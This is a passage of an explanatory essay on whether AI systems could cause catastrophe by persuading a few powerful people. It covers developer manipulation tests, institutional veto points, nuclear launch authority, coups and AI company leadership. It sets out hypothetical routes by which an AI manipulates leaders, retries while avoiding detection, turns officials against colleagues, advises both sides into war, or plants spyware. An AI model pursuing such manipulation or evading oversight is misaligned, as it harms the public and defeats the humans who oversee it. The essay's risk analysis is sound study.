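If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to document a safety case and have an internal governance body approve it before releasing the model externally. Google also recommends protection against theft, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. It does not recommend the most expensive protection, arguing that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. This reasoning, like OpenAI's criterion, fits mass exposure better than the persuasion of key individuals.

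The framework classifies manipulation as misuse, and it requires safeguards against misuse only when Google releases a model externally. Those rules would not cover a model that manipulated Google's own executives before release, but separate rules on misaligned models do cover high-risk use inside the company.

Other developers test for the same risk. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of the dangerous capabilities xAI assesses, along with cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

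### What the tests measure

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested a new model against its threshold. The test had 610 participants in Britain. As in Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, some talked to a persuasive chatbot and others read flashcards with arguments. The chatbot had a list of manipulative tactics it could use.

Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It stayed well below the alert threshold, which Google sets below the critical level as an early warning. Gemini 3 Pro also solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that greater general ability does not automatically bring an equal gain in persuasion, although a test of this size could have missed a modest gain.

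Google also counted how often the models used manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor but was not measurably more effective. In their larger set of nine studies, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of such tactics did not consistently predict success. A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is just by counting manipulative tactics in its transcripts.

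The nine studies also give reason to be cautious about applying these results to powerful people. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. If findings from British survey workers do not hold for Indian ones, they may not hold for a prime minister either.

Researchers may not cause participants serious harm, which limits what such tests can show. Google's participants risked no more than a small bonus. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post about the studies, King (2026) says Google is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes situations, including conversations about deeply held beliefs. Google also plans to test audio, video and AI agents, but none of these plans involves months of contact with a decision-maker.

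### How governments define the danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by about 30 countries, came out in February 2026. It concluded that in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that manipulation with AI had been documented in the real world but was not yet widespread. Hackenburg and colleagues published their comparison of AI with experts four months later, so the first conclusion now understates what AI can do in conversation. The review informs governments but does not set a level at which a model becomes too persuasive.

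European rules come closer to doing so. The AI Act bans significantly harmful manipulation, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers should assess. OpenAI has signed the code, so it still has to consider the risk in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

Akbulut and colleagues note that these European definitions depend mainly on harmful outcomes. Their own definition also covers the method, because they consider bypassing someone's reasoning harmful in itself. Neither approach covers every dangerous case. For example, an AI might talk a defence minister into a disastrous war with accurate facts and reasons the minister had time to consider, and regulators might struggle to show that the AI had manipulated anyone.

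## Whether persuading a few people is enough for catastrophe

However persuasive AI becomes, winning over a powerful person would cause a catastrophe only if that person could get others to carry out the decision. A prime minister who wants a war needs the support of ministers and generals, and often a parliament, but a president who wants to launch a nuclear weapon may need nobody's consent. The danger therefore depends on how many people have to agree, who could refuse, and how much time they would have.

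### Supporters and vetoes

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2020), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues analyse rulers by the people who keep them in office. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition can run to millions of voters, while a military dictator may need only a few dozen generals. In Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita explains that leaders always have rivals, so they have to reward their coalition well enough to stop its members defecting.

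Countries whose rulers depend on a small coalition are more exposed to a ruler's mistakes. If an AI talks a ruler into a ruinous policy, a ruler who depends on thirty generals can pay them to stay loyal while everyone else suffers, whereas one who depends on millions of voters can't compensate them all and will probably lose office. Even in a democracy, though, the fear of losing office restrains only a leader who expects the policy to fail, and a good persuader would have convinced the leader that it will succeed.

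Some decisions need several people's consent. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls a person or body a veto player if the status quo cannot change without their agreement. A British government with a majority in parliament is a single veto player, whereas a coalition government contains several. Tsebelis argues that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows and as their positions diverge. Two veto players who want the same thing offer little more protection against change than one.

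Vetoes also protect a country only from harmful action. If a government has to shut down a dangerous AI system or close its borders in a pandemic, a persuader could cause a catastrophe by convincing a single veto player to refuse.

### All of three, or any of twenty

Assume that an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each person it tries, and that one person's response doesn't affect another's. Its overall chance depends heavily on whom it needs:

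- all three people whose consent a decision needs: 0.1³ = 0.1%
- a majority of a five-member board: 0.9%
- any one of three people who could each block a decision: 1 − 0.9³ = 27%
- any one of twenty people who could each act alone: 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The last figure holds only if the AI can fail many times without anyone noticing. Suppose instead that each failure has a 20% chance of being noticed, which would end the campaign. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of succeeding, an 18% chance of failing and being noticed (90% × 20%), and a 72% chance of failing unnoticed. If the AI keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, it has about a 36% chance of success (10 / 28).

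| Chance that a failure comes to light | Chance of persuading one of twenty people first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Reporting failed attempts could therefore protect a government or company even if individuals remained just as easy to persuade. But officials may not report what happens in private chats.

An AI adviser that people consult every day can also try again. If each attempt to persuade someone has a fresh 10% chance of success and the same risk of exposure, the AI eventually succeeds 36% of the time. Its chance of persuading all three people whose consent it needs rises from 0.1% to 4.6% (0.357³). This estimate is probably too high, because someone who has rejected an argument nine times is unlikely to be as open to it the tenth time.

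The calculations also assume that people respond independently, which they might not if one system advises them all. In the extreme case, an argument that persuades one of them persuades everyone. The chance of persuading all three people is then 10%, up from 0.1%, and the chance of persuading at least one of twenty is also 10%, down from 88%. A shared adviser therefore weakens rules that require several people to consent, but makes it less likely that at least one person in a large group will give way.

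An AI could also coordinate people who trust it but don't trust one another. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines five people with different skills who cooperate because they all trust the same AI. But people can also warn one another about the AI. If a general rejects a suspicious suggestion and tells the defence minister about it, the minister will be harder to persuade and may have the system switched off.

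Nobody has measured these probabilities for real officials, so the arithmetic is useful only for comparing institutions. That comparison depends on how each institution makes decisions.

### Nuclear launch

In the United States, one person's consent is enough to authorize a nuclear strike. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to the first months of the nuclear age. The National Security Council wrote it into policy in 1948. President Kennedy saw no logical reason for the arrangement and remarked in 1962 that "History had given him this power." The Department of Defense reaffirmed the president's sole authority in 2024.

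According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, an order would go through these steps:

1. The president talks to the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who describe the situation and the options.
2. The president chooses a prepared plan or, if there is time, asks for another one.
3. The president confirms his identity to the Pentagon with codes that he carries on a card.
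4. Strategic Command, which controls the weapons, carries out the order.

Military leaders advise the president, but he doesn't need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule him. Officers have to obey a legal order. They could object that a strike would break the laws of war, for instance by being out of proportion to the threat, but the Congressional Research Service expects such doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

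If missiles were already approaching, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. An AI would hardly have time to make a new argument, but it could have spent months convincing the president that a particular enemy was planning to attack. Ambiguous radar data would then look like confirmation. The United States has also never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and a president considering a first strike could take as long as he liked to decide, which would give an AI time to persuade him.

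A persuader could also influence the people who draft a leader's options. In April 1945, less than two weeks after becoming president, Harry Truman read a memo about the atomic bomb by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Knight-Boyle points out that the memo assumed the United States would use the bomb, and would use it on Japan. Some historians conclude that Truman never really decided to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki but inherited those assumptions. A differently worded memo might have changed nothing, since the project had been heading in that direction for years, and Truman could still have stopped the bombings. But if advisers can shape such a decision by choosing what to leave out, an AI that drafts a president's briefings could too.

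No president has ordered a nuclear attack in the 81 years since, despite wars, false alarms and advisers who recommended one. That record is reassuring, but it is compatible with a risk of up to about 4% a year. Also, for nearly all of that time, presidents had no AI advising them.

Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. If a first strike needed the consent of both the president and a second person, and each had a 10% chance of being persuaded, the chance of persuading both would be 1%, provided that the two didn't rely on the same adviser.

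### A seizure of power

A president who decides to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep paying salaries. All of them can refuse, or obey so slowly that the attempt fails. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but many carried out their orders half-heartedly. Members of parliament got past them and voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it.

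An AI that persuaded only the president would therefore achieve little. If a coup needed five senior commanders and the AI had an independent 10% chance of persuading each, it would persuade all five once in 100,000 attempts. In practice, commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side looks likely to win, so persuading the first two could make the other three much easier to persuade.

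Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a coup needs. Past plotters needed many people to fight and govern for them, but AI systems could eventually do much of that work. They worry about three situations: a government could build AI systems that are loyal only to its leader, someone could secretly build a loyalty into systems that others trust, or a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems.

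Their argument doesn't depend on AI being persuasive, but if they're right, persuasion is more dangerous. If machines replaced the forces of four of the five commanders, an AI that had already won over the president would need to persuade only one more person, and its chance of success would rise from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In the terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition would have shrunk, which would also make it cheaper for the leader to keep its members loyal after the coup.

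Military AI could also make a coup harder. It is hard to predict whether soldiers will refuse an order, but developers could train every military AI system to refuse illegal orders. If someone tampered with the training, this protection would fail in every system at once. A leader who replaced soldiers with AI would also have few humans left to control the AI, so a coup on behalf of a human could end with the AI in charge.

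### The leadership of an AI company

At an AI company, the most dangerous decisions may look like ordinary business. A chief executive might give a model access to more of the company's computers, shorten a safety test to meet a release date, or move staff from security to product development. The chief executive can often approve such steps alone. Colleagues may see no reason to object, because each step is legal and routine.

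*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would gain a lot from persuading such an executive. Programmers around the world use the leading companies' models to write software, so an AI in control of one company could hide spyware in a vast number of other people's programs. It could also talk to the company's users, who number almost a billion. But the chief executive's consent wouldn't be enough to plant the spyware. Engineers would have to make the change or fail to notice it, and outside security researchers would have to miss it too.

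Selectorate theory also applies to companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and investors, who were in practice part of his winning coalition. Employees could use the same power to stop a chief executive who had fallen under an AI's influence. They could also protect one whom the board was trying to remove, especially if they trusted the AI themselves. Threats to resign become less effective as AI does more of the company's work.

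| Setting | Who must agree | Who could refuse | Time to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear launch | The president | Officers who think the order illegal | Minutes |
| Seizure of power | The leader and enough soldiers and officials | Commanders, troops, parliament, courts | Hours to months |
| Risky decision at an AI company | Often only the chief executive | Board, staff, investors, regulators | Days to months |

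### Leaders who already ask chatbots

A persuader also needs access to these people, and everyday use of chatbots may provide it, which would combine the two routes.

*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Time's account of a December 2025 meeting at which President Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. Trump ordered the operation the following month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

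Trump reportedly asked Grok about a military operation, and its answer seemed to come true. This is some evidence of how a leader comes to trust an AI system, but it doesn't show that Grok changed his decision. He was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and a human analyst could easily have given the same answer.

Two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House to preserve all official exchanges with chatbots. InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026) reports that they objected to Trump consulting Grok instead of Congress and warned that outsiders, including a chatbot's developer, could manipulate its answers. The White House replied that it keeps the records it is required to keep. In *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, Han (2026) reports that when journalists asked Trump how he uses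 AI, he said he didn't want to tell them.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more open and published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his side in a political dispute. His office said he had used it to check legal facts, not to make government decisions. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, a response to questions about the case, Bryson (2026) argues that there is no simple way to monitor whether a leader is using AI well. She thinks the best protection is a surrounding network of people who hold the leader to account.

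Ministers and officials use chatbots for more routine work:

- Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. His ministry told AlgorithmWatch, in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, that he had not used any in his role as minister.
- The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, described trying an AI tool on a pension bill and being astonished by what it offered, down to specific wording.
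- Britain's Redbox, a chatbot for civil servants, had over 6,000 users who sent about 30,000 messages a week in 2025, before the government moved to commercial products.
- Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has said that other members of his cabinet use AI in their daily work, as Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, reports.
- In November 2026, an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech. Downing Street says nobody used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026).

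None of this shows that an AI has persuaded a leader to do something harmful, and the known requests from leaders to chatbots are mostly mundane. Britain released seven ChatGPT prompts written by its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, including one asking which podcasts he should appear on. But governments publish few prompts, and leaders have the most reason to hide the important ones.

A chatbot can give biased advice without any plan to persuade. AlgorithmWatch asked language models the kinds of questions that officials might ask. In one test, the researchers changed only the politician for whom the model was writing, from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat. The model reversed its answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, even though the prompt had repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. The tests were few, and similar changes often made no difference.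 Still, the result fits the worry in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026) that AI will give leaders "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

AlgorithmWatch also warns that officials who ask similar chatbots similar questions may mistake the matching answers for a consensus. For example, three departments might give a minister the same advice because they all used the same model, and the minister might assume they had reached it independently.

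### Rivals, delay and reversibility

Leaders have other advisers, who increasingly have their own AI systems. If one system recommended an invasion, the foreign ministry could ask another to find flaws in the plan. A second chatbot's opinion ended Allan Brooks's delusion. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects more people to compete for power once AI gives everyone access to good persuasion, which would spread power more evenly.

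Competition protects a leader only if the rival's advice reaches them, and captured leaders in the past often kept critics away. Rival systems may also make the same mistakes, because developers train them on similar data. The best protection would be an adviser who uses a different system and whom the leader can't dismiss, but few governments require one.

Delay gives people more chances to notice a mistake. If there is a 5% chance each day that someone discovers the problem and stops the decision before it takes effect, the chance over 30 days is 79%. Delay can protect budgets and treaties this way, but it does little to protect against a nuclear launch. Leaders can also avoid delay by declaring an emergency, and a persuader would have good reason to recommend that.

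People can reverse many bad decisions. South Korea's parliament ended martial law within hours, and a company can take a faulty model offline. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight or get back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Other decisions become harder to reverse over time. For example, a leader who has seized power can replace the judges and generals who might have reversed the takeover.

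### What could an AI argue for that a human could not?

Some sceptics ask for an example of a catastrophic policy that an AI could talk leaders into but a human adviser could not. Such a policy is hard to name because humans have already argued for nearly everything. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Kennedy to bomb and invade Cuba. Kennedy listened to other advisers and chose a naval blockade.

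Persuading a few people could lead to catastrophe through a series of smaller decisions. An AI could persuade ten officials, one at a time, to stop trusting particular colleagues, each for a plausible reason. If the officials then dismissed those colleagues, no single dismissal would be a catastrophe, but together they could remove everyone who would have objected to a catastrophic decision later. A human adviser could try this too, but only in one government at a time, while an AI could try it in many at once.

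An AI could also advise both sides in a crisis, which no human adviser could do. If two hostile governments used the same system, it could warn each that the other was about to attack, and each would see the other's preparations as proof. The scenario is less likely between the United States and China, which have their own AI companies, than between two smaller countries that buy from the same supplier.

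Sceptics reply that if leaders follow an AI because it is usually right, the problem is misplaced trust in a competent adviser rather than persuasion. Limits on how persuasively a model can argue would not stop a leader from deferring to it, so governments would also need to test whether its advice is sound and check whose interests it serves.
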